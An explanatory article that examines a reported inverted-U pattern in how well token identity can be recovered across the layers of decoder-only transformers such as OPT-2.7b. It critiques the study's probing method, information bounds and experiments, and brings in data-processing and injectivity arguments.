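# How decoder-only transformers keep and lose token information across layers: the reported inverted-U "forgetting" pattern

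## What does a layer of a language model hold about a token?

A transformer language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, or piece of text. In *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, Wang, Ding and Zou (2025) reported that the original text becomes easier to recover from these vectors up to the middle layers of OPT-2.7b, then harder. In RoBERTa-large, they found that recovery declines steadily from the first layer to the last. They attributed the late decline in OPT-2.7b to its training to predict the next token.

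Whether that explanation holds depends partly on how the two models work and partly on which of several measurements "recover" refers to.

### From text to vectors and back

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama-2-7b has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Common words usually get one token each, while rarer words get several, and the cuts can fall in odd places. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Llama-2-7b, whose tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. The example here is the sentence "The ferry left at noon", with each word treated as one token for simplicity.

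The model first looks up each of the five tokens in a table to get a vector, called the token's embedding. The embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so the embedding of "left" doesn't distinguish the verb from the direction. The models trained for *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) add a second vector for the token's position, so the starting point (layer 0) contains the token's identity and its place in the sentence but nothing about the words around it. Many newer models introduce position during the attention step instead.

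Each layer then changes the vectors in two steps, for which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the full equations. The attention step moves content between positions. For the position of "left", an attention head computes a weight for every position it may draw on, with the weights summing to one. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix and sums the results in proportion to the weights. A layer has several heads, each with its own matrices, and the model adds all their outputs to the vector already at "left". If one head puts most of its weight on "ferry", the vector at "left" now contains something about a ferry, which is good evidence that "left" is a verb. The feed-forward step involves no exchange between positions. A small network transforms each vector on its own, and the model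 adds that result too. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to the vector r at one position:

r′ = r + attention output

r″ = r′ + feed-forward output, computed from r′

The next layer starts from r″. Both steps add to the vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which the parts of the network communicate across layers and positions. The sum can lose information, because the vector has a fixed number of dimensions and a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution or add so much that the earlier contribution becomes hard to pick out.

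A token representation, which many papers call a "hidden state", is the vector at one position after one layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the token representation by one more matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

### Two kinds of model and two training objectives

OPT-2.7b is a decoder-only model and RoBERTa-large is an encoder-only model. Their layers have the same parts, but attention can draw on different positions in each. A decoder has a causal mask, which sets the attention weight on every later position to zero. In "The ferry left at noon", "left" can therefore draw only on "The", "ferry" and itself. An encoder has no such mask, so "left" can also draw on "at" and "noon". The causal design lets a model generate text from left to right, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) calls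 it the dominant design for large language models. Because of the mask, a decoder's representation of "The" stays the same whatever words follow, and only the last position can draw on the entire text.

The training objectives differ too. In next-token training, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens at every position, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. At "left", the correct answer is "at". In masked-token training, the model has to restore tokens that the training procedure has altered. Voita and colleagues followed the recipe of BERT, an early and influential encoder, which picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. If the procedure picks "left", the correct answer at that position is "left". Newer recipes often mask more of the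 text. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, masked 30% for most of training.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, treats next-token prediction as a special case of masked prediction in which everything to the right is hidden. That is fair, but it plays down the fact that masked training scores the final vector on the token at its own position, while next-token training scores it on the token after that. A decoder can still have a use for the current token because, as Voita and colleagues note, a token's representation also helps build the representations of other tokens. The vector at "ferry" therefore has to remain useful to later positions as well as help predict "left".

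Models that differ in attention mask nearly always differ in training objective too. Weller and colleagues trained matched pairs of encoders and decoders, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and layer sizes, but the two models in each pair still differ in both mask and objective. OPT-2.7b and RoBERTa-large are a much looser comparison because they also differ in size and training data.

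### Bits, and how to estimate them

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about something before seeing any evidence. For a token T that takes each possible value with probability p, it is

H(T) = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose the token is "ferry", "train", "bus" or "plane", each with probability ¼. Then H(T) is 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to settle which one it is. Mutual information is the reduction in this uncertainty that comes from observing something else, here a representation R:

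I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

If the representation only narrows the options to "ferry or train" or to "bus or plane", one yes-or-no question remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If each token produces vectors that no other token produces, the mutual information is 2 bits, which is the maximum because there were only 2 bits of uncertainty to remove. For a vocabulary of 32,000 equally likely tokens, the maximum would be about 15 bits. It is lower in real text because some tokens are far more common than others.

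These definitions allow any method of recovering the token from the vector. That makes mutual information the natural measure of what is *present* in a representation, but also makes it hard to compute for vectors with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Most studies train a probe instead. The procedure, described in Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is to run texts through a trained model, collect its representations at one layer, train a separate classifier to predict some property from them, and test the classifier on examples it was not trained on. Repeating this at every layer with token identity as the property gives a curve over depth. Wang and colleagues used a linear probe, which computes each vocabulary entry's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector.

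*Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) estimates mutual information from a probe's average log loss, which is the mean of −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the right answer. Subtracting this loss from the entropy gives an estimate that, sampling error aside, is never higher than the true value. In the example with four tokens, where the entropy is 2 bits, an average loss of 0.5 bits implies at least 1.5 bits of mutual information. Accuracy is a cruder measure, because a probe that gives the right token a probability of 0.3 and the other three slightly less scores the same as one that gives it 0.99.

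Because the estimate errs on the low side, a poor score has two possible explanations: the information is gone, or the probe can't get at it. A toy case shows how far apart they can be. Let only "ferry" and "train" occur, equally often, and let the representation be a single number. "Train" always produces 0. "Ferry" produces −1 in half of its contexts and +1 in the other half. The number identifies the token every time, so the full 1 bit is present. But a linear probe can only cut the number line at one point, and the best it can do is three right answers in four. A probe with one hidden layer can respond to the distance from zero and get them all. (The name for what a given family of decoders can extract is usable information.)

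The same thing happens in real networks. Choi and colleagues probed a 24-layer speech model for the word being spoken, and the linear probe's estimate was highest in the middle layers. They then retrained all the remaining layers of the network as a more powerful probe. Its estimates were higher and the hump in the curve was less pronounced, so at least part of the inverted U came from the linear probe's limits. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the general point that one has to ask separately whether information is present, whether a linear decoder can extract it, and how complex the decoder needs to be.

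High scores can also mislead, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. One check that Belinkov reviews is to give each word a random label and see how well the probe learns those labels. Linear probes tend to do badly on this test, which suggests they are less prone to memorising. Another check is to probe a network with random weights. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, did this and found that the current token becomes harder to read with depth even before any training. A score that falls with depth is therefore weak evidence on its own that training has taught a model to discard the token.

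### Four quantities with different curves

So far "what a layer holds about a token" has sounded like one quantity. Studies of the subject measure at least four.

| Quantity | What the probe has to predict | In "The ferry left at noon" |
|---|---|---|
| Own-token information | The input token at the same position | "left", from the vector at "left" |
| Neighbouring-token information | An input token a few places away | "ferry", from the vector at "left" |
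| Whole-text information | Every token of the input | All five words, from the vector at "noon" |
| Next-token information | The token one place to the right | "at", from the vector at "left" |

Own-token and neighbouring-token information need not follow the same curve over depth, and the architecture alone gives some reason to expect that they won't. Own-token information starts at its maximum because the embedding identifies the token. Neighbouring-token information starts low. Before the first attention step, the vector at "left" contains nothing from "ferry", and a probe can only use the fact that some words come before "left" more often than others. Attention then adds information from the neighbours, so this curve can rise.

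In an encoder, attention can copy information about the next token into the current token's vector. In a decoder, the causal mask prevents this, so the vector at "left" can be informative about "at" only to the extent that the words up to and including "left" make "at" predictable.

Storing information about a whole text demands much more of a single vector than storing the other kinds of information. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a system to rebuild 16-token passages from the last token's representation alone, and it recovered roughly half of the tokens. Each of the 16 tokens could still be easy to read at its own position. The result also doesn't show whether the last position still holds its own token or mainly the gist of what came before.

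Kim's probes show two of these curves moving in opposite directions within the same ordinary 12-layer decoder. The measure is log loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so lower is better. Guessing the previous token from the current token alone gives a loss of 5.24 nats. A linear probe on the layer 10 representation reduced this to 2.16, but by layer 12 the loss was back up to 3.98. The next token became easier to predict, with a probe loss of 3.69 nats at layer 12, compared with 5.24 for a guess from the current token alone. Voita and colleagues found a similar pattern for a token's own identity, using estimates of mutual information instead of probes. In their next-token model, information about the input token falls with depth while information about the output token rises.

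Even for a single quantity, the curve can depend on which tokens go into the average. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b to predict the current token, the three before it and the one after. At the last token of a name or multi-token word, such as "astern" in "northeastern", the probes' accuracy on both the current and the preceding tokens dropped within the early layers. They saw no such drop across the other tokens. A text with many long names would therefore show a steeper early fall in average accuracy than a text of short common words.

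In Kim's result, information about the previous token rises and then falls across the layers. This is easy to explain, because attention brings that information in and the last layers replace it with information about the prediction. An inverted U in information about the token itself would be much more surprising, because the embedding already identifies the token before the first layer.

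## What did the study that reported the inverted U measure and find?

Wang and colleagues' main aim was to compare how well language models understand text without using benchmark tasks, where scores depend on the dataset and task format as well as the model. In their May 2025 paper, they define understanding as the mutual information between a text and the model's representation of it, so a model counts as understanding a text better when its representation preserves more of it. They derive a way to estimate this quantity and use it in four experiments, one of which compares layers.

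### The two theorems

Nobody can easily compute the mutual information between a whole text and many thousands of numbers, so Wang and colleagues first break it down into single tokens. Write S for a text of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, and R for its representation. Their first theorem is

I(S; R) ≥ Σ I(tᵢ; R) + Δ, where Δ = H(t₁, …, tₙ) − Σ H(tᵢ)

The term Δ corrects for double counting. Suppose a text is either "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability, and R identifies which. R then provides 1 bit about the first word and 1 bit about the second, but only 1 bit in total, because either word determines the other. Here Δ is 1 − 2 = −1, which brings the total to the correct 1 bit. Δ is never positive, and it is strongly negative in ordinary text, where words are good predictors of one another.

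The second theorem links the information about a token to recoverability, P, which is the average probability that the best possible decoder restores a token correctly from R:

average I(tᵢ; R) ≥ P log₂(|V| − 1) − H_b(P)

Here |V| is the number of entries in the vocabulary, and H_b(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P.

This comes from Fano's inequality, a result from the 1950s. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call it arguably the most versatile and widespread tool for proving that no method can accomplish a task. Researchers usually use it to show that every method must make errors if the data contain too little information. Wang and colleagues instead use it to infer that if a decoder makes few errors, the representation must contain a lot of information.

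The derivation is short. Suppose a decoder guesses the token from R and is right with probability P. Two questions are then enough to settle what the token is. The first is whether the guess was right, and the answer is worth at most H_b(P) bits. If the guess was wrong, which happens with probability 1 − P, the second question is which of the other |V| − 1 entries is correct, and that is worth at most log₂(|V| − 1) bits. The uncertainty that remains after seeing R is therefore limited:

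H(t | R) ≤ H_b(P) + (1 − P) log₂(|V| − 1)

Subtracting this from the token's entropy gives a lower bound on the information:

I(t; R) ≥ H(t) − H_b(P) − (1 − P) log₂(|V| − 1)

This form holds for any distribution of token frequencies. To derive their theorem from it, Wang and colleagues assume that every vocabulary entry is equally likely, so that H(t) = log₂|V|. In a large vocabulary, log₂|V| and log₂(|V| − 1) are almost equal, so they cancel.

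### How many bits is that?

If P = 0.82 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, log₂(49,999) is about 15.6, and 0.82 × 15.6 is 12.8. Subtracting H_b(0.82), which is 0.68, gives the theorem's lower bound of 12.1 bits of information per token.

That is probably more than the token's entropy. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*, Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026) measured an entropy of about 10.5 bits per token in English text for a common type of tokeniser with 16,000 entries, roughly 76% of the maximum for that vocabulary size. If the same proportion held for 50,000 entries, the entropy would be about 11.9 bits, which is less than the theorem's figure for the information the representation holds about the token. The general form, with H(t) = 11.9, gives 8.4 bits.

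A hypothetical case shows the problem without guessing at proportions. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) found that the 2,500 most frequent words make up about 75% of two large collections of web text. Suppose a representation identifies each of those words perfectly but shows only that any other word is rare. P is then about 0.75, for which the theorem gives at least 10.9 bits. Telling 2,500 words apart takes at most 11.3 bits, and this representation does so only three-quarters of the time, which makes at most 8.5 bits. Separating common words from rare ones adds 0.8, so the true figure is at most 9.3 bits, which is below the theorem's minimum.

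The two versions of the bound give curves of the same shape over depth. The vocabulary and the text are the same at every layer of a model, so the two versions differ by a constant (3.7 bits in the first example).

This is only a *lower* bound, which makes the layer curves hard to interpret. With an entropy of 11.9 bits, a recoverability of 0.82 means that the information is between 8.4 and 11.9 bits, and a recoverability of 0.60 means that it is between 4.6 and 11.9 bits. So if recoverability fell from 0.82 to 0.60 between two layers, the representation might have lost no information and only become harder to decode.

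The guarantee for whole texts is weaker still. Together, the two theorems show that the information about the text is at least H(S) minus the uncertainty left over at each token, which can be as much as 3.5 bits per token at P = 0.82. H(S) isn't large, because context makes most words fairly predictable. A small language model in Kim's vocabulary study had an average loss of about 3.1 nats, or 4.5 bits, which is a ceiling on the entropy per token of that kind of text. The theorems would then guarantee at most about 1 bit per token. At P = 0.71, the leftover uncertainty could be 5.4 bits per token, so the bound falls below zero and the theorems guarantee nothing about the whole text.

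### The recovery test

In the experiments, the decoder is a linear probe with the same weights at every position, so it can produce different tokens at different positions only if it gets a different vector at each one. The test therefore measures how much information each position's vector holds about its own token. In the theorems, by contrast, the decoder can use everything in R to restore each token.

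Wang and colleagues trained this decoder with binary cross-entropy, which treats each vocabulary entry as a separate yes-or-no question. At each position, one answer should be "yes" and tens of thousands should be "no". The scores don't form a single probability distribution over tokens, so the loss can't be used directly to estimate information in bits in the way that Choi, Jung and Watanabe used log loss. A softmax probe would have given such an estimate without Fano's inequality.

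For each of the seven models, Wang and colleagues trained a decoder on the representation just before the last layer, using texts from DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopaedia descriptions. They then tested the decoder on 200 randomly chosen texts from each of several other datasets, including news (AG News), reviews (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon), question-answering text (QNLI) and responses written by ChatGPT.

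They scored the results with measures from translation and summarisation research. Token F1 combines the share of restored tokens that appear in the original with the share of original tokens that the decoder restored. BLEU-1 also counts matching words but penalises outputs shorter than the original. Neither measure is exactly the theorem's P, so the figure of 12.1 bits above, which uses OPT's F1 on AG News as P, is only a rough conversion.

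| Model | Type | Token F1, AG News | BLEU-1, AG News | Token F1, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Encoder | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| OPT | Decoder | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | Decoder | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 | Decoder | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| GPT-Neo | Decoder | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Falcon | Decoder | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

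Both encoders have a higher F1 than every decoder on both datasets, although the decoders are much larger. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the encoders' access to the words on both sides of a token. That is an odd explanation for a test of how much information a vector holds about its own token, since that information can get into the vector without attention.

Some of the differences seem to come from the test itself. DistilBERT has the best F1 on AG News but by far the worst BLEU-1. A possible reason is that the most widely used version of DistilBERT converts all text to lower case. If the study used that version and a case-sensitive BLEU-1, news text full of names would lose many exact matches.

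OPT trails RoBERTa-large by 0.06 on AG News but by only 0.015 on QNLI, and every decoder-only model does better on QNLI than on AG News. QNLI's passages come from Wikipedia, as do the DBpedia descriptions on which the linear decoder was trained. So the decoder-only models' representations are nearly as easy to read as RoBERTa-large's when the test text resembles the training text. Part of the gap on other datasets may also reflect how well the linear decoder handles unfamiliar text, rather than how much information the representations hold.

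### The layer curves

Wang and colleagues plotted recoverability against depth for two of the seven models, RoBERTa-large and OPT-2.7b, rescaling depth to fit both on the same axis. In RoBERTa-large, recoverability starts high and declines gradually from the first layer to the last. In OPT-2.7b, it starts low, rises sharply, peaks in the intermediate layers and then declines towards the output.

The evidence for late "forgetting" comes from one decoder, OPT-2.7b, though their abstract presents it as a feature of decoder-only models in general. They published no layer curves for Mistral, Llama 2, GPT-Neo or Falcon, or for DistilBERT, one of the two encoders. The comparison of all seven models uses a late layer, where OPT-2.7b is already past its peak, so the size of the encoders' lead depends on the layer chosen.

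Wang and colleagues propose that OPT-2.7b first enhances information about its input tokens and then selectively discards it to concentrate on predicting the next token. They cite work by Skean and colleagues in support, but no experiment in the study tests this explanation. Testing it would have required changing the training objective while keeping the rest of the model the same. The first half of the explanation is also puzzling, because an embedding that identifies the token leaves nothing to enhance.

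### Longer texts

Recoverability also falls as texts get longer. The shortest texts in this experiment are Amazon reviews and the rest are Yelp reviews, so the first increase in length also changes the source.

| Length in tokens | RoBERTa-large, F1 | OPT, F1 | RoBERTa-large, BLEU-1 | OPT, BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 100–300 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
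| 300–800 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 800–1,500 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Wang and colleagues report that long texts hurt the decoders more, but their numbers don't clearly support this. Between the second and third rows, F1 falls by 0.06 for RoBERTa-large, an encoder, and by 0.05 for OPT, a decoder.

The collapse in the last row is suspicious because BLEU-1 falls to between 0.20 and 0.29 for all seven models, despite their different designs and sizes. RoBERTa-large and DistilBERT accept at most 512 tokens, so the end of an 800-token text has to be cut off before either model can process it. The researchers don't mention a length limit, but if they cut every text at the same length, the decoders would show the same collapse even though they accept 2,048 tokens or more.

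BLEU's penalty for short outputs lets us check whether truncation explains the collapse in scores. When the original has r tokens and the rebuilt text has only c, the penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c). If a 1,050-token original lost everything after the 512th token, the multiplier would be about 0.35. Multiplying the BLEU-1 scores for texts of 300 to 800 tokens by this figure gives predicted scores of 0.26 for RoBERTa-large and 0.23 for OPT, compared with reported scores of 0.27 and 0.25. The match is poorer for DistilBERT, with 0.22 predicted and 0.29 reported, but truncation explains most of the collapse without any sudden loss of information inside the models.

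### Training models to be more recoverable

If understanding is preserved information, training a model to preserve more should make it better at tasks that require understanding. Wang and colleagues tested this on OPT-2.7b, Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7b. They froze the last layer to keep the model's mapping to its outputs intact. They then trained all the earlier layers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using the loss from the recovery test. They did not train the models on the evaluation tasks.

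OPT's accuracy at classifying AG News stories by topic rose from 0.706 to 0.760. In the retrieval task, which was to find scientific papers relevant to a claim, the share of relevant papers that appeared among its first five results rose from 0.291 to 0.341. The other two tasks were to judge how similar two sentences are, scored by correlation with human ratings, and to cluster biology papers by subject, scored from 0 to 1 by agreement with the true categories.

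| Model | Sentence similarity, before | After | Clustering, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7b | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.157 | 0.159 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.857 | 0.859 | 0.106 | 0.156 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.891 | 0.909 | 0.034 | 0.144 |

Every score improved, but the gains varied widely. OPT gained a good deal in classification and retrieval but only 0.0006 in sentence similarity, which is too little to be meaningful. Mistral's clustering score more than quadrupled, but it started close to zero and ended below OPT's score before any fine-tuning.

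Wang and colleagues didn't run a control that trained the same models on the same articles with a different objective, such as ordinary next-token prediction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recoverability from the effect of further training on clean encyclopaedia text. Recoverability training may well do something useful here, since there's no obvious reason why next-token training would improve clustering. But the claim needs that control, which would have taken little compute. They also report only task scores for the fine-tuned models, so we don't know how much recoverability rose or whether OPT's late decline disappeared.

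### Is recoverability a measure of understanding?

A model that copied its input would get a perfect score. If it represented each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place, a linear decoder could restore every text without error, and the mutual information would be at its maximum. Yet the model would encode nothing about grammar, meaning or which words go together. The definition also implies, awkwardly, that RoBERTa-large understands a text best at the first layer, where its recoverability is highest, before it has done most of its processing.

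In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) built networks that are invertible by design. The exact input can always be recovered from the output, so these networks preserve all the information in the input whatever their weights are. The researchers gave them the top halves of images of handwritten digits and trained a linear classifier to name the digit from the output. A linear classifier trained on the raw pixels got about 85% right. Some of the invertible networks led to higher accuracy, and others, which the researchers had deliberately trained to make the classifier's job hard, led to much lower accuracy. All the networks preserved the same amount of information, so that amount can't explain why some representations were more useful than others. The researchers add that a compressed image file also preserves all the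 information in the image, but a linear classifier would probably do badly on its raw bits.

Other papers have reached similar conclusions using different methods. *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018) reports that maximising information about the complete input often isn't enough to produce useful representations, though it helps reconstruct the input. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) judges a representation by how much information it has about the input and about what the network has to predict. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* goes further and treats learning as keeping only what is relevant to the objective. On that view, OPT-2.7b's late decline might be a sign that the model is working as intended.

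*Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models* (Yang and Wang, 2024) uses a rival definition that copying wouldn't satisfy so easily. It compares the reduction in entropy for a sequence of tokens with the reduction for individual tokens, and is meant to capture what the tokens mean together, beyond what each contributes alone.

The best defense of Wang and colleagues' measure is that preserving information is necessary for understanding, even if it isn't sufficient. A model whose representation no longer distinguishes "The ferry left at noon" from "The ferry left at nine" can't answer a question about the time, however sophisticated its processing. All seven models have also learned to predict words from context rather than just copy them, so differences in how much of the input survives could still be informative. And because the decoder is linear, the test in practice measures usable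 information, and a scrambled representation that preserved everything would score badly. This answers part of Tschannen and colleagues' objection.

They can also point to the success of reconstruction in search engines. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes several methods that compress a text into a single vector and train a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the text from it, which pushes the vector to capture more of the text's meaning. In *Less is More*, Lu, He and colleagues (2021) found that this can fail when the decoder is powerful, because it can fill in much of the text from what it has learned about language without using the vector. The team got better results by deliberately weakening the decoder, and a linear decoder is about as weak as one can be.

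The analogy is imperfect, though, because those methods have to fit a whole text into one vector. The encoder can't simply store every word, so it has to select the important information. In the recovery test, each token has its own vector with plenty of room for a copy, so nothing forces the model to make that selection.

The study's figures are also evidence against using recoverability to rank models. On AG News, tokens are easier to recover from OPT (F1 of 0.82) than from Mistral (0.78), but Mistral is much better at classifying the same kind of news stories after fine-tuning (accuracy of 0.896, compared with 0.760 for OPT). The fine-tuning results are better evidence for a narrower claim, that making tokens easier to recover within a given model can improve it at some tasks, though the study lacks the control needed to establish even that.

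## Can information about a token increase from one layer to the next?

An embedding already identifies its token, so the early rise that Wang and colleagues found in OPT-2.7b is hard to explain as a gain in information. If their curve starts at the input embedding, such a gain is mathematically impossible.

### The ceiling at layer 0

The general rule is the data-processing inequality. If a function turns R into Z without drawing on anything else, then for any T

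I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; R)

The rule holds because anyone who has R can compute Z from it and then use any decoder that works on Z. R is therefore at least as informative about T as Z is. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the rule to BERT and concluded that its vectors contain no more information about properties such as a word's part of speech than the original sentence does.

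If every vocabulary entry has a distinct embedding, the information a position holds about its own token starts at its maximum, the token's entropy H(T), so no layer can raise it above that.

The inequality applies to a layer as a whole, because each layer computes its vectors from the vectors at several positions. At a single position, information can fall and then recover. Suppose a text has two tokens, each independently "ferry" (+1) or "train" (−1) with equal probability. In layer 1, attention adds the first position's number to the second position's, so the second position holds 2, 0 or −2. A 2 means that both tokens are "ferry" and a −2 that both are "train", but a 0, which occurs half the time, gives no information about the second token. The second position's information about its own token therefore drops from 1 bit to 0.5. The first position still holds its own number, so layer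 2 can subtract that number from the second position's and restore the information to 1 bit, the maximum possible at any layer.

At layer 0, the best possible decoder would score 100%, because it could use a lookup table. Wang and colleagues plotted the scores of a trained linear decoder, so a rise from the embedding upwards must be a rise in what that decoder extracts. If the first point on the OPT-2.7b curve is instead the output of layer 1, a recovery like the one in the example is possible in principle.

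### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the decoder into account. Choose a family of decoders V, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average log loss that any member can achieve:

H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(T | R)

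Here f(T | R) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct token after seeing R. Usable information is the improvement over the best that the family can do without seeing R:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible decoder. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could in principle decrypt it. But a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the message until someone decrypts it, so computation alone can make information usable.

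A transformer layer can do the same on a small scale. Take the earlier toy case in which "train" always produces 0 and "ferry" produces −1 or +1. A linear decoder can get three in four right, but its usable information is 0 bits. Any weight that makes "ferry" more probable at +1 makes it less probable at −1, and the confident mistakes add more log loss than the correct answers remove, so the decoder does best by giving both tokens a probability of ½ every time. If a feed-forward step replaces the number with its absolute value, "train" is at 0 and "ferry" is at 1, and a linear decoder can get as close to the full bit as we like. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can combine high mutual information with low usable information.

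Researchers disagree about how far to restrict the decoder. Pimentel and colleagues argue that one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. I think that is right if the goal is to estimate mutual information, but wherever the layers preserve everything, a perfect probe would score the same at all of them, and a curve over depth would be pointless. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a definition of how easy information is to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) proposes measuring the information that a learner can extract after a given number of training examples. This measure approaches usable information as the number of examples grows without limit, and it too can rise when a layer processes its input.

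### Why might OPT's embeddings be hard to decode?

It would be natural to blame the low starting score on the weakness of linear decoders, but a linear decoder can read bare embeddings perfectly. Write eᵢ for the embedding of vocabulary entry i, and give that entry the score

eᵢ · x − ½|eᵢ|² = ½|x|² − ½|x − eᵢ|²

The left side is linear in x, apart from a constant for each entry. The right side is highest for the entry whose embedding is closest to x. If x is an embedding, the closest one is its own, so the decoder is always right. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough number brings its log loss as close to zero as we like. So even linear usable information starts at its maximum, unless something else has been mixed into the embedding or the decoder family limits the size of the weights. The low score must come from one of these, or from training that didn't find the best decoder.

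The length of the vectors could greatly affect training. Suppose "ferry" and "train" are equally common and have the embeddings +a and −a. The embeddings carry one bit whether a is 1 or 0.01. A linear decoder multiplies the embedding by a weight w, which starts at zero, to get a score for "ferry". Each step of plain gradient descent changes w in proportion to a, because the gradient has the input as a factor, and the score is w times the input, so it grows in proportion to a².

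With a learning rate of 1 and a = 1, the decoder gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 after ten steps. With a = 0.01, it takes about 100,000 steps. After 1,000 steps the probability is still only 0.51, and an estimate based on log loss would put the information at about 0.035 bits instead of 1. (Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, would shrink the gap from a factor of 10,000 to roughly 100.)

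The decoder's top guess would still be correct in this example, because the two tokens are equally common. In real text, the decoder also learns a bias for each token that favours common ones, and this bias grows at the same speed however short the vectors are. Until the scores computed from the vectors are large enough to outweigh the biases, the decoder will keep guessing common tokens where the right answer is a rare one.

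This explanation fits the fact that RoBERTa-large normalises its vectors before the first layer and OPT-2.7b doesn't. It also fits *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025), which found that in Llama 3 and Qwen, two other families of decoder-only models, the average length of the vectors at each text's last position grows with depth, often sharply in the final layers. If OPT-2.7b follows the same pattern, this growth alone would make a decoder with a fixed training budget do better at deeper layers. But growth that continues to the end can't explain why recoverability later falls.

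Another possible cause is that OPT-2.7b adds a position vector to each embedding, so the same token produces a different vector at every position, and one linear decoder has to handle them all. But RoBERTa-large does this too, and its curve starts high. The two models also differ in vector size. OPT-2.7b's vectors contain 2,560 numbers and RoBERTa-large's contain 1,024, so OPT-2.7b's decoder has about two and a half times as many weights to learn. Pimentel and Cotterell found that high-dimensional vectors can hurt a learner that has very little data. That might help explain why OPT-2.7b starts lower than RoBERTa-large, but not why it then improves, since its vectors have the same dimension at every layer.

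Wang and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations. Two checks that take little compute would help. One is to rescale the embeddings before training the decoder. The other is to subtract the position vectors and then look up the nearest embedding, which requires no training.

### Is the token gone by the last layer?

For most modern decoders, a theorem implies that the late fall in the curve is not a real loss of information, although the data-processing inequality would allow one.

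Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a decoder-only transformer gives different prompts different vectors at the last position, with probability one over the random choice of starting weights. A map that never sends two different inputs to the same output is called injective.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. If every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, then so is this distance. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of falling in such a set. One choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and it can be found, for instance, by making an attention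 head put nearly all its weight on the first token that differs. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result extends to all pairs at once. Training doesn't undo it, because a step of gradient descent can't map a region of weights that has volume into a set of measure zero.

Von Strauss extends the argument to each layer separately. In a causal model, the vector at "left" is also the last vector of the shorter prompt "The ferry left", so it identifies all three words, including "left" itself. For the models that the theorem covers, own-token information therefore stays at its maximum at every layer, and any measured inverted U reflects how much of that information was extracted.

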